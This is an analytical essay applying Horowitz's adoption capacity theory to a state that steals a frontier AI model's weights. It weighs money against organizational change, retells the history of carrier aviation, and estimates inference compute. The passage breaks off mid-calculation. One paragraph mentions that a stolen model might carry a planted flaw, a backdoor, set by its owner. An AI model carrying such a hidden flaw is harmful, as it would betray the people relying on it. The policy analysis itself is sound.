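# Military adoption capacity and the value of a stolen AI model

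## Adoption capacity theory and what a thief gets with a model

Adoption capacity theory explains how new ways of fighting spread among armed forces and shift power between states. The political scientist Michael Horowitz set it out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that adopting a military innovation requires both the money to buy or build the technology and an organization able to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it. Rich states can raise the money more easily than others, but they do not always find it easier to change their organizations. Several wealthy, experienced navies had the new equipment but used it poorly.

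A state might obtain a copy of a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, without the developer's consent. Adoption capacity theory can help identify what else that state would need to strengthen its military. Horowitz's book predates such models, and no published study appears to have tested the theory on a stolen one. The definitions, predictions and historical cases are Horowitz's, but any conclusion about stolen models is an inference from his theory.

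### What the files contain and what they lack

An AI model turns an input into an output by a very long calculation, and the model's weights are the numbers used in that calculation. In training, developers run vast amounts of text and other data through the model while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's outputs. For a frontier model, this takes months and a great deal of compute, a term that covers the chips, the data centers that house them and the power they draw. The trained weights are stored as a set of files. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about one terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary hard drive.

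Inference means running a finished model to get an answer or an action, and a single run costs very little compared with training. Horowitz noted in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that whoever creates an algorithm bears the heavy hardware costs, but the finished algorithm is software, which travels more easily than ships or missiles. He was writing about narrow systems that do one task. Frontier models are far larger, and their weights have to sit in the chips' memory while the model runs. A single copy of a one-terabyte model needs at least ten chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. A small headquarters might manage with that, but a military that wants ten thousand analysts to consult the model at once, or wants it to work on many long tasks in parallel, needs a data center.

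A state can also acquire capable models without stealing any. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A state can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one without access to the stronger model's weights. The state still has to pay for training, and the distilled model usually falls short of the original, whereas a thief gets the original. Given these alternatives, a stolen model's value to the thief depends on how much better it is than the best model the thief could already run. That margin may be wide or narrow depending on the year.

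A military would need several things that are not in the stolen files. The most obvious are chips and power. It would also need operational data, because a model trained mostly on public text has no information about where an enemy brigade was this morning, how much ammunition is left in a depot or what a particular radar picks up in bad weather. Somebody has to collect such data, put it in usable form and keep it current. Engineers have to connect the model to sensors and command networks, many of which are old, secret and incompatible with one another. Commanders have to decide which actions the model may take without human approval. The officers who use it also need training, since trusting every answer is as much of a problem as ignoring them all.

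The developer's know-how is harder to see. Its engineers know how to run the model cheaply, which tools and instructions get the best results from it, where it tends to fail and how to build the next version. Little of this knowledge is in the weights, and a thief without it is left with the stolen version while the developer builds a successor.

Money can buy some of the missing items, especially chips, if someone will sell them. Trained users, new procedures and working links between rival services depend mostly on organization, and data depends partly on each. Horowitz built his theory on roughly this division between money and organization.

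### Why a technology is not yet an innovation

Horowitz studied what he calls major military innovations. *Book Review*, a critical essay on the 2010 book, quotes his full definition, which covers "major changes in the conduct of warfare" that matter to leading militaries and aim to turn capabilities into power more efficiently. A new device meets this definition only if it comes with a new way of fighting.

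The nineteenth-century French navy illustrates the gap. Larsen (2018), in *Power and Arms*, a master's thesis that applies the theory to modern warships, retells the example from Horowitz's opening pages. Between 1850 and 1880 the French were the first to develop shell guns and the first to deploy a steam-powered warship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship. They gained no lasting advantage over Britain because disputes inside the navy kept the inventions out of its strategy. Every country in Europe had railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the middle of the century, as Horowitz (2018) points out, but the Prussian army pulled ahead by working out how to use them together to move and concentrate troops.

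By this definition a stolen model is a technology, and the theory predicts nothing about it until someone specifies the way of fighting it is meant to support. The same weights could be used to draft staff reports faster or to direct swarms of drones, and the two uses could require entirely different things from the military.

Horowitz dates the spread of an innovation from its demonstration point, the moment when the first user's actions make its full potential reasonably clear to other states. For the atomic bomb this was Hiroshima. An innovation may incubate for years or decades before that point. The British used tanks at Cambrai in 1917, but the German army didn't show what tanks, radios and aircraft could do together until the Second World War. After the demonstration, adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few risk-takers adopt first, the majority follows quickly, and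 the laggards adopt last.

In Horowitz's scheme, as Larsen reproduces it, the demonstration also shows other states what adoption requires, and they can compare that with what they have. A thief who copies a frontier model before anyone has shown its best military use would lack this information and would have to invent that use itself. That puts the thief closer to the French position than to that of a navy that builds battleships because it has watched someone else's win. A thief who acts after a rival has fought with such a model knows much better what to build around it.

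### Measuring the two demands

Financial intensity is Horowitz's term for the resources that an innovation requires. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit of hardware and on whether the underlying technology has civilian uses. It is low when units are cheap and the technology has civilian uses, high when units are expensive and the technology is purely military, and medium in the mixed cases.

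Unit cost matters partly because it affects how freely a military can experiment. Larsen contrasts the rifle, which existed for some two hundred years before industrial production made it cheap enough to appear regularly on the battlefield, with the B-2 bomber, which costs one to two billion dollars per aircraft. A military can't run trials with B-2s the way it can with rifles. Civilian demand matters because commercial firms pay for development and then sell to everyone. Merchants who wanted fast freight built the dense railroad networks that armies later used, so no army could keep railroads to itself for long.

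These measures give conflicting results for AI. The enormous civilian market for models lowers financial intensity, while the expensive chips raise it. It is also unclear what counts as a unit. A second aircraft carrier costs about as much as the first, but a second copy of a model's files costs almost nothing to make and becomes expensive only when someone runs it. A thief avoids paying for training and the research that led up to it, but still has to pay for inference.

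Organizational capital is the less tangible of the two demands. Horowitz describes it as a "virtual stockpile of change assets", meaning a military's accumulated ability to alter its doctrine, education, training and structure when warfare changes. Because nobody can observe it directly, he breaks it into three determinants and measures each by a proxy.

Critical task focus is how narrowly a military defines its purpose. An organization that defines its purpose broadly can accept a new method as another way of doing the same job. One with a narrow definition tends to confuse the job with the usual way of doing it, and so sees a new method as an attack on the job itself. Horowitz codes this from internal documents, such as statements of intent and plans. The US Marine Corps, which defines its objectives broadly, scores better than the US Army.

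Experimentation is the effort a military puts into trying disruptive ideas, and Horowitz codes it from budget data. Larsen considers general spending on research and development a poorer guide, because an organization can spend heavily on research and get only refinements of its last success.

Organizational age is meant to measure rigidity. Established groups inside a military defend their share of the budget and their route to promotion, and they get better at this the longer they have been in place. Horowitz counts age from the state's last regime change or defeat in a major war, rather than from the founding of the service, because he reasons that such a shock clears out old arrangements. The reviewer in *Book Review* doubts that age indicates rigidity, since an old organization may have lasted because it was good at adapting. The objection is fair, and it makes age the weakest of the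 three measures.

These proxies measure the adopter. To estimate how much organizational capital an innovation requires, Horowitz uses that of the state that introduced it as the benchmark for later adopters. Larsen concedes that this benchmark is flawed, since the first user may have had more than it needed and later adopters may need less. Frontier AI poses a more basic problem, because there is no first user to measure as long as no military has built a new way of fighting around a frontier model.

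### When adoption succeeds

Horowitz separates a state's decision to adopt an innovation from its success in doing so. The decision depends on the state's threats, geography, domestic politics and information as well as its means. After the Napoleonic wars, for instance, the British army could have adopted mass mobilization but chose not to, because its leaders saw little prospect of large land campaigns in Europe and feared unrest at home. States can also respond by trying to counter the innovation cheaply, allying with a state that has it, allying against that state, or withdrawing into neutrality.

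Success depends on a stricter rule, that the state's financial resources and organizational capital must each exceed what the innovation requires. A surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of the other, so by this rule a navy cannot compensate for a bad promotion system simply by spending more.

Adoption capacity theory implies that stealing a model lowers the financial requirement for adopting it, perhaps by billions of dollars, but not the organizational requirement. Theft could allow a state to succeed if it had lacked only the means to train a frontier model, but it would help little if the state already had the means and its services do not share data and its officers gain nothing by changing their routines. This inference assumes that the technology does not itself reduce the organizational work. That assumption is safe for ships and bombs, but less safe for a system that can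 write software, draft plans and teach its users.

Larsen, following Horowitz, adds that great powers are the states most likely to attempt adoption and fail. They have the most to lose by giving up their rank, so they may attempt an adoption that their organizations cannot complete. Success in the previous era makes this worse, because a military that has invested heavily and well in one way of fighting has more to dismantle.

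### What the combinations predict

An innovation can have high or low financial intensity and high or low organizational demands, which makes four combinations. For each, Horowitz makes predictions about how fast the innovation spreads, the first-mover advantage (the edge an innovator keeps until others adopt) and the balance of power.

When an innovation's financial and organizational demands are both low, as with chemical weapons, it spreads fast. The first user gains a small, brief advantage, and the balance of power changes little. An innovation that is expensive but organizationally easy spreads at a medium rate and, except in extreme cases, gives the first user a fairly small advantage. It favors states that are already powerful, because they can pay for it. An innovation that is cheap but organizationally hard also spreads at a medium rate, but it gives the first user a larger advantage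 and endangers the established powers more, since a smaller, more flexible rival may manage the change before they do. Horowitz puts Napoleonic warfare and blitzkrieg in this group. When both demands are high, few states adopt the innovation, it spreads slowly, and the first user can enjoy a long advantage that changes the balance of power for decades.

The book tests these predictions on four cases.

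| Innovation | Money required | Organizational change required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Most naval powers dropped out, sided with the United States or turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | The gap between major powers and other states widened; many able states relied on an American alliance instead |
| Battlefleets of all-big-gun battleships | Medium | Medium | After an initial period of inferiority, newer naval powers such as Germany gained on Britain |
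| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it; older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not |

The battleship case shows how an innovation can hurt the leader even when the leader introduces it. *The Diffusion of Military Power* argues, according to Chavez's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, that HMS Dreadnought was so much better than earlier battleships that it devalued existing fleets, and Britain had the largest one to replace, a burden Germany did not share. On suicide bombing, Horowitz argues that established groups with many layers of decision-making had trouble changing tactics that had served them well, though other scholars dispute the data behind this case.

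Knowledge lowers the cost of nuclear weapons more than it does in any other case. Horowitz expected the financial intensity of a bomb to fall over the decades as information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience. He also noted that a state can build up a nuclear program gradually and still end up with a significant capability. Even a crude bomb is enormously powerful, and a military needs few new practices to possess one.

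The value of a stolen model therefore depends heavily on which combination it belongs to. If inference remains expensive and the model is easy to use, the nuclear pattern would hold, and theft would mostly help states that are already rich. If inference is affordable but reorganizing a military around the model is hard, the right comparison is blitzkrieg, where the advantage went to whoever changed first and the incumbent's budget mattered less. The thief might then do better than the owner or get almost nothing, depending on its organization.

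### The aircraft carrier

Horowitz returned to the carrier example when he wrote about AI in 2018. Of the four examples, it is the closest to a stolen model, because one navy had the invention and others used it better. The Royal Navy had the first carrier by 1918. It was also the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch spotter aircraft that would help its battleships shoot more accurately. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, came to treat the carrier as a floating airfield that could strike on its own.

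According to van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, Britain sent the United States the design of its first purpose-built carrier in late 1917. This was a gift between allies, but it resembles a theft in that the recipient got the originator's best technical work without paying for it. The US Navy's work afterward was largely organizational. In 1921 it set up a Bureau of Aeronautics, which Admiral William Moffett ran until his death in 1933. A 1925 law reserved carrier commands for aviators, so an ambitious officer could fly without ruining his career. Officers at the Naval War College played through carrier battles on paper and found that striking power depended on how many aircraft a ship could get into the air at once. Captain Joseph Reeves, who had headed the college's tactics department, then took command of the experimental carrier Langley, solved the practical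 problems of launching and landing more aircraft, and had the ship working as an operational unit by 1926.

Britain lacked almost all of these supports. The government merged the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force in 1918, and the officers who had experimented with carrier strikes went with it. Promotion in the air force depended on belief in strategic bombing, and its leaders opposed any increase in the number of aircraft that carriers could hold. The navy had four early carriers that it could not afford to replace, and their limits shaped its ideas. In van Tol's phrase, it was "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships." The Admiralty regained control of its aviation only in May 1939 (Lockhart 2018, *Naval Aviation Development in World War II*). By the end of the war, most of the British Pacific Fleet's air wings were flying American aircraft.

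Two of Horowitz's determinants fit this history well. The Royal Navy had a narrow critical task, the gunnery battle between fleets, and after 1918 it had few means of experimenting with anything else. Organizational age explains less, because neither Britain nor the United States had recently lost a major war or changed its regime, yet their navies developed differently.

Britain's lag in carrier aviation also has competing explanations. *Naval Air Operation*, a study of carrier development in the Second World War, cites the historian Till for the view that Britain's strategic environment accounts for much of its lag behind Japan and the United States, and adds that disarmament between the wars did further damage. Money and luck also mattered. The naval treaties of the 1920s stopped the Americans from finishing Lexington and Saratoga as battle cruisers, and the two ships became large and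 very useful carriers. Van Tol doubts that the Royal Navy could have overcome the technical obstacles even if it had grasped the idea of the carrier as a strike weapon, because it could not afford to replace its unsuitable ships and aircraft. In Horowitz's terms, Britain was short of both money and organizational capital, and the case does not cleanly separate their effects.

The American success also came more slowly than short accounts suggest. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, shows that the US Navy remained centered on the battleship until Pearl Harbor. In exercises, the carrier Saratoga made a surprise strike on the Panama Canal in 1929 and Lexington attacked Pearl Harbor from the air in 1932, but the official reports treated both results cautiously. In 1942 American carriers were still fighting singly or in loose pairs with improvised communications, and the navy lost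 Wasp and Hornet in the Guadalcanal campaign. The Pacific Fleet got a common doctrine only in mid-1943, and the mature system, in which several carriers fought as one force under shared radar and fighter control, arrived in early 1944.

That is more than twenty-six years after the British plans crossed the Atlantic. Organization explains only part of the delay. In the 1920s naval aircraft could not carry a bomb capable of sinking a capital ship, and reform would not have changed that. But the aircraft were good enough well before 1942, and it took heavy losses for procedures to catch up with the equipment.

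By contrast, Japan entered the war with better carrier aircraft, more experienced pilots and a refined doctrine, and by Horowitz's standard it had adopted carrier warfare. But it trained too few pilots to replace those it lost, and Jones finds that its commanders could not use the lessons of their defeats to fight better. A military can meet the requirement for adoption and later fall below it, which a rule based on crossing a threshold does not account for.

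Scholars also disagree about what the case implies for leading powers. Horowitz presents the United States as a rising naval power with less to unlearn than Britain. Wildenberg (2005), in *Midway*, calls the US Navy the dominant player and treats the carrier as one of the few revolutions in warfare that a dominant player carried out successfully. The implication depends largely on which navy is considered the incumbent in 1920. The same ambiguity would arise with frontier AI, because the American military leads in most things but the Chinese military has been growing fast.

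After the war, the first-mover advantage lasted as long as the theory predicts for an innovation with high demands of both kinds. *Passing the Baton*, a history of the carrier in Asia, notes that the American carrier fleet has been larger than all others combined, in both tonnage and number of ships, since the summer of 1945. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. China had been working on it for two decades by 2018, when Horowitz judged that it was only beginning to build real competence. The reviewer in *Book Review* objects that Horowitz defines success so strictly that only the United States qualifies, although France operates a capable, somewhat smaller carrier. The record would look less lopsided if adoption were treated as a matter of degree. The same caution applies to AI, where a military could benefit considerably from a stolen model without transforming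 itself.

Inventions also kept coming from Britain. The angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the optical landing aid, which together made the modern jet carrier possible, were all British. Hone and Friedman, in *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*, ask how the US Navy took advantage of them so quickly. Part of the answer is surely that by then it had the deck crews, the doctrine and the aviators in senior posts, and could add a foreign invention to the system it already had.

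## The view that organization limits what a stolen model is worth

The US Navy quickly adopted British inventions for carrier decks because it already had a carrier force that could use them. One view of AI theft applies the same reasoning to stolen models. A military that has already changed its doctrine, data systems and personnel rules could gain a great deal from a stolen model, but one that has not would gain little, however good the model is. The works that support this view deal with AI and military power in general, and none examines a military's use of a stolen frontier model.

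### An enabling technology

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. He calls it an enabler, a general-purpose technology that people build into many other things. Militaries might use it to steer vehicles without a human operator, to interpret information such as drone video, or to help command a battle by combining data from many sources. None of these uses counted as a military innovation in his sense in 2018, and he thought AI was not yet even at the stage of the first tanks in the First World War.

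That is a difficulty for his own theory, which deals with major innovations, and he accepts that it needs adapting before anyone applies it to AI. He adapts it by asking how use of the technology might change warfare, what might stop particular militaries from using it well, and how it would spread.

Horowitz expects that if training stays too expensive for most countries, algorithms will spread only by deliberate routes, namely trade, agreements between governments, and espionage. Espionage could include stealing a trained algorithm, which can run without the hardware that produced it. He cites the Soviet theft of atomic secrets as a precedent for how technologies with no civilian version spread. He also expects reliance on these routes to slow the spread of AI and lengthen the innovator's lead.

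He did not ask what a thief could do with the algorithm. His theory implies that stealing it does not reduce the organizational change needed to use it, because the stolen files do not alter how the thief's armed services share data, whom they promote or what their commanders are willing to delegate. On a rival view, the cost of running the model limits the thief more than organization does.

### Doctrine

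A military with a new model has to decide how to use it. In battle management, for example, software matches sensors to weapons across a whole operation and proposes or issues orders faster than a human staff could. Officers would have to work out which decisions to leave to the model, how often a commander checks them, and what a unit does when it loses its network link. They would have to test their ideas in exercises, drop the ones that fail, and write down and teach the rest. The force itself might then need rebuilding, perhaps around large numbers of cheap drones instead of a few expensive aircraft. Horowitz expected this rebuilding to meet the most resistance because it threatens the specialties that lead to high command.

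Horowitz's most extreme example of the stakes is the Battle of France in 1940. Both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft that could have supported ground troops. He attributes the German edge to blitzkrieg, a new concept of operations for using this equipment together. On this account, a French agent who stole the blueprints of a German tank in 1939 would have gained France very little, since it already had good tanks.

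Some of Germany's success against France in 1940 came from better-equipped tanks and a badly placed opponent. Many French tanks had no radio, and the Allies sent their best mobile forces into Belgium while the main German attack came through the Ardennes to the south. Still, the two sides' equipment was similar enough, and the result lopsided enough, to show that whether an army has a technology is a poor guide to how well it will use it.

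The thief could also steal the owner's doctrine documents, but a doctrine is written for particular sensors, weapons, terrain and allies, and the thief will have different ones. Horowitz cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence, which shows that militaries often copy the form of stronger ones even when it does not serve their interests. A thief that reorganized its forces to look like the owner's could make the same mistake.

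The view that organization decides the outcome doesn't automatically favor the model's owner, since a thief with a flexible military could benefit greatly from a stolen model. Horowitz thought the danger of failing to adapt was greatest for the American military, because the world's leading military tends to believe it is ahead until it is too late. He wrote that a Chinese military more willing to use algorithms for battle management might gain an advantage that shifted power in Asia.

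### Data infrastructure

Once the thief's officers have agreed on a method, the model still needs a supply of facts about the war. For it to use a single radar contact, the radar's software must record the contact with its time, position and margin of error. A network must carry that record to the place where the model runs, in a format that other systems share or that someone has written a program to translate. A ship may have seen the same aircraft and given it a different number, so a person or program has to work out that the two reports describe one aircraft. All of this has to happen within seconds, even while the enemy jams the network. If the air force owns the radar, the navy owns the ship and neither will open its network to the other, the model gets only one service's reports, and a better model would get no more.

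In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a 2026 interview in Texas National Security Review, Horowitz says that a chatbot trained on the whole internet will not help anyone detect a Russian missile launch sooner, because that task depends on data collected for the purpose. There are no real examples of a nuclear attack, so developers have to train models on simulated ones. He adds that human operators train on the same simulations, so the lack of real examples is not a reason to prefer people over AI.

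Even the country with the best models has this problem. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025) that the US government is behind on the hardware, computing power and knowledge management that advanced models require. They blame decades of bureaucracy and of agencies keeping their systems separate, and they expect fixing this to cost billions of dollars, especially at the Pentagon. A rich thief can therefore solve part of the data problem by buying servers and hiring engineers, but money helps less when one service refuses to let another see its files.

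A stolen model might contain some military data if the owner had adapted it for its own forces. That would be a serious intelligence loss, since the thief might learn how the owner plans and what its sensors can detect. But the model would still lack the data on the thief's own depots, units and radios that it would need to direct them.

### Approval, careers and trust

An official has to accept responsibility for putting a model into a command network, and will want it tested first. A military that licenses a model can ask the developer what went into its training, where it tends to fail and when a fix is coming. One that stole the model cannot, though it may have stolen some of the documentation too. If it also wants to hide the theft, it can tell only a few people where the model came from, and those few must do the testing.

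Slow approval reduces the value of a stolen model because other models keep improving. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, puts the best open-weight models only about three months behind the state of the art. A thief that took a year to test and connect a stolen model could end up with a weaker model than it could by then download for free. If the stolen model was far ahead of anything public when the thief took it, the thief would have longer to use it before public models caught up.

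Horowitz also relies on the political scientist Stephen Rosen, who found that militaries adopt innovations when they change their promotion rules so that people with the new expertise can rise. Battle management would need officers who understand both military operations and how the AI system behaves. Dotterrer was in the first cohort of a US Army program that trains experienced officers in machine learning. He explains that such people are hard to replace because fitting a model to a particular military problem depends on tacit knowledge of one organization, while general research crosses borders within weeks.

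According to an article by Captain Nathaniel Fairbank that Dotterrer cites, these officers do worse in promotion than the army as a whole, although the program attracts some of the army's strongest candidates academically. The program takes four years, and officers return with little time left for the posts and courses that promotion requires. This is one small program in one country, and the army set up a formal career track for AI officers in December 2025. Still, the program shows how a military with excellent access to models can lose the people who would make them useful, and a military that stole a model could lose such people too.

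Adoption also depends on trust. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that senior leaders are more likely to use a technology if it is simple to operate and behaves in ways they can predict and explain. In the 2026 interview, he says some people ignore an algorithm that is better than they are. Others show automation bias, trusting an algorithm more than its record warrants, for example by treating one that is right 80 percent of the time as if it were right 95 percent. In a study he published with Kahn, people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and people who knew more came closer to the right level. A military that hands a powerful model to hastily trained staff would probably have many people in the middle group.

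Commanders have further reasons to doubt a foreign model. The developer may have trained it to refuse certain military requests, or the owner may have planted a flaw and allowed the theft. The thief's engineers can test for both, but they cannot easily prove that nothing is wrong. Commanders who suspect the model will have staff check each answer, which uses up the time the model was supposed to save.

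Politics could instead speed up adoption. Horowitz argues that autocrats distrust their own people and so are tempted by any system that reduces the number of people they must rely on. An autocracy that stole a model might therefore override its officers' doubts and put the model into service sooner than a democracy would. He also observes that leaders of all kinds like to keep control, which is a reason not to delegate too much. It is hard to say which motive would prevail, and even if a leader forced unwilling officers to adopt the model everywhere, they could fail to use it properly.

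### Data and judgment as complements

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, gives a reason to expect that a better model won't shrink these obstacles. It starts from the economics of complements, which are goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, for example, people buy more butter. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, where prediction means filling in missing information from the available data. The complements of prediction are good data and clear judgment, so both become more valuable as prediction improves.

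Judgment, in their sense, means deciding what outcomes are worth. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella. In war, these decisions concern which objectives matter, how many losses are acceptable and whom the force may attack. A machine can apply the answers many times if commanders can settle these questions in advance. When the answers depend on the situation, someone, often a junior officer far from headquarters, has to make a fresh judgment each time.

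Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the judgment is easy to define. Machines can take over much of the work in logistics and administration, where both conditions hold. In intelligence and planning, data are plentiful but judgment is difficult, so people have to guide the machine and audit its results. Targeting can have a clearly defined goal but poor data, and an automated weapon may then fire on civilians or friendly troops. In strategy and command, data are usually sparse and judgment is difficult, so people keep the advantage. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the conditions that are worst for prediction to be the most common in military operations.

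A stolen model gives the thief predictions, which are getting cheaper anyway. Data and judgment, which determine how much those predictions are worth, stay as scarce as before. The essay reaches a similar conclusion about military power generally. It predicts that human capital, leadership, doctrine, policy and culture will separate winners from losers, and raises the question of whether the PLA has the skill, flexibility and experience to use AI in wartime.

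Goldfarb and Lindsay find the same pattern in earlier waves of automation. Industrial machines moved troops and delivered fire, and digital networks later collected and distributed information. Each wave relieved people of one task but created other work for them. Guided weapons let forces shrink, for instance, but choosing and coordinating precise targets required more complicated command arrangements and larger headquarters. The staff spent their time connecting systems, negotiating access to data and fixing faulty software.

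A competent enemy would also attack the complements directly. It could adopt tactics that the model was not trained on, feed false data to its sensors, or place military targets where striking them would cause a political scandal. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI works best in settings with stable institutions and that war tends to destroy such settings. Militaries that adopt AI are therefore likely to build more elaborate procedures around it, which may become too complex for them to manage.

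Goldfarb and Lindsay discuss an example of missing judgment, Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, in The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*. They blame Russia's intelligence failures mostly on an insular leadership, and only a little on the quality of its data and analysis. Its planners failed to prepare for determined resistance, and better logistics software could not have made up for that. A very capable model might have warned them, but Russian leaders would still have had to listen, and they already had people who could have told them the same thing.

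The main weakness of this argument is that it predates today's frontier models. Goldfarb and Lindsay treated machine learning as prediction and explicitly set aside the prospect of machines matching the human mind. A frontier model can write the code that connects two databases, clean up badly labeled records and draft a plan that sets out the risks. These tasks make up much of the work Goldfarb and Lindsay expected people to do, and a thief who steals the weights gets the ability to do them. Their account of judgment holds up better. A model can advise a government on its aims, but someone with authority has to choose them and decide what to risk. A model also cannot locate a hidden brigade if no sensor or agent has seen any trace of it.

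Some tasks may stay out of reach even for much stronger AI systems. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that even AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks would not let a state reliably destroy an opponent's whole nuclear force in a first strike. The operation is too complex, nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys or move its weapons at random. This is about the hardest task in warfare, however, and his argument is much weaker for supply, maintenance or planning an ordinary air raid, which militaries can practice.

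US Army thinking has moved in the same direction as Goldfarb and Lindsay's. The foreword to US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) says that decision advantage comes from the design of systems that combine people and machines, and that faster computation is unlikely to deliver it. It recommends systems that keep responsibility clear, show users how uncertain an answer is and encourage them to question it. A thief would have to do that design work for its own staff.

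### Access without results

Horowitz and Kahn's 2025 article argues more broadly that adoption decides who gains from a general-purpose technology. The German engineer Nikolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but Ford, an American company, led the early car market because of how it produced cars. Electricity took far longer to spread, with more than a century between Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning and power outlets in most homes. Horowitz and Kahn wanted the US government to put less effort into racing toward a single decisive system and more into using existing ones. They feared that the United States could build the world's best models and still fall behind countries that used AI better.

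Horowitz and Kahn's most relevant evidence comes from business. By some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results, and according to industry surveys, 88 percent of pilots never reach production. The consulting firm Gartner forecast that by 2027 companies would scrap 40 percent of their deployments of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Horowitz and Kahn attribute many of the failures to trouble integrating the AI with other systems or to a poor match between the tool and the problem. These companies had lawful access to the models and could call the vendor when something broke. A thief would start with less help and, if it were a military, usually with older systems and more secrecy.

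These figures are better evidence that access alone does not guarantee results than of how often a determined military would fail. A company that tries ten cheap ideas and keeps one has a 90 percent failure rate but may be satisfied with the outcome. Most of the projects used models much weaker than current ones, and the Gartner figure is a prediction. Horowitz and Kahn also relied on the limits of 2025 models, such as shallow reasoning, and much of that part of their argument is now out of date because models have improved.

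### Three rivals and one theft

An invented example shows how the inference works. Suppose, on ten-point scales, AI-run battle management requires 8 points of money (5 to train the model and 3 to run it) and 7 points of organization. Rival A is rich but rigid, with 9 points of money and 4 of organization. Rival B is poor but flexible, with 4 points of money and 8 of organization. Rival C has 4 of each. Under Horowitz's rule, a state succeeds only if it exceeds both requirements. Each rival then steals the model, which cuts the money requirement from 8 to 3.

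| Rival | Money | Organization | Before the theft | After the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | Fails on organization | Fails on organization |
| B | 4 | 8 | Fails on money | Succeeds |
| C | 4 | 4 | Fails on both | Fails on organization |

Only B gains the new capability. In general, let T be the cost of training, R the cost of running the model and O the organizational demand. Before the theft, a state needs more money than T + R and more organization than O. Afterward, it needs more money than R and still needs more organization than O. Theft therefore turns failure into success only for a state that already exceeds O and whose money lies between R and T + R, here between 3 and 8. Rival A saves the 5 points it would have spent on training, but under Horowitz's rule it cannot convert them into organization.

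A pass-or-fail threshold is a crude way to describe any military, because it implies that a state with 6.9 points of organization gets nothing from the model while one with 7.1 gets the full benefit. A gentler rule, not Horowitz's, would give each state a share of the full benefit equal to the smaller of its two ratios of supply to demand, one for money and one for organization, up to 100 percent. Before the theft, A would get 57 percent, because it has 4 of the 7 points of organization it needs, and B and C would each get 50 percent, because they have half the money they need. After the theft, B would rise to 100 percent, C would rise to 57 percent and A would stay at 57 percent. B still gains by far the most, but under this rule A and C also have forces that an opponent could not safely ignore.

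The result also depends heavily on the invented numbers. If running the model required 5 points instead of 3, B would fail under the original rule and the theft would help nobody. If the model did enough of the organizational work itself to lower that demand from 7 to 3, all three rivals would succeed after the theft, and A could have succeeded without stealing by training a comparable model of its own.

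## The view that computing power and money are the tighter limit

In the three-rival example, training the model cost 5 points and running it cost 3. Another view of AI theft focuses on the running cost. Theft lowers financial intensity, but the remaining cost may still be too high, because a state needs chips for every hour it runs the model.

The view draws on work about national AI industries. The RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) treats AI systems as virtual employees and argues that a country can field only as many as its chips can support. It compares chips to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make many units of it. The commentary does not discuss theft, but its argument extends easily to it, since a thief gets the design of the product and none of the production lines.

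### Why running a model takes so much compute

Horowitz's 2018 view that a finished algorithm needs little hardware fitted the narrow systems of the time. A program that finds vehicles in drone video runs once for each image and fits on a modest computer. A frontier language model is far larger and runs once for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second for eight hours runs the model 1.44 million times.

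On each pass, the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators handle many users' requests in the same pass so that they share one fetch, which makes a model that serves thousands of people cost much less per person than one that serves ten. A military that wants its own copy at each headquarters, for secrecy or in case the network fails, gives up part of that saving.

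Long jobs need even more computing power because the model keeps a record of what an agent has read and written and consults it for every new token, so the job takes up more memory and computation as it goes on. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek cut off long conversations for non-paying users in November 2026 to save scarce computing power. Users also reported daily caps and a limit on the length of their input. An agent that spends six hours planning an air operation uses the chips in the same way as a very long conversation. If the staff want ten agents to try the problem separately so they can pick the best plan, they need ten times as much computing power.

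The 2018 belief therefore holds for copying a model and for light use of it. It fails for thousands of agents working all day.

### How many chips would an army of agents need?

Leading American developers publish little about how many chips serve each user, so any estimate for a stolen model rests on assumptions. GLM-5.5, an unreleased model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, has about 3 trillion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per weight, just holding one copy of a model that size would take 38 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

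Large models commonly use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose this one uses 100 billion. Each of those weights requires about two arithmetic operations per token, so each token takes about 200 billion operations. An H100 can do roughly a quadrillion operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so suppose it averages a tenth of that. At that rate, it produces 500 tokens a second, enough for ten agents that write 50 tokens a second each. Agents also read files, messages and their own earlier work. If reading takes half the chip's time, one H100 supports five agents.

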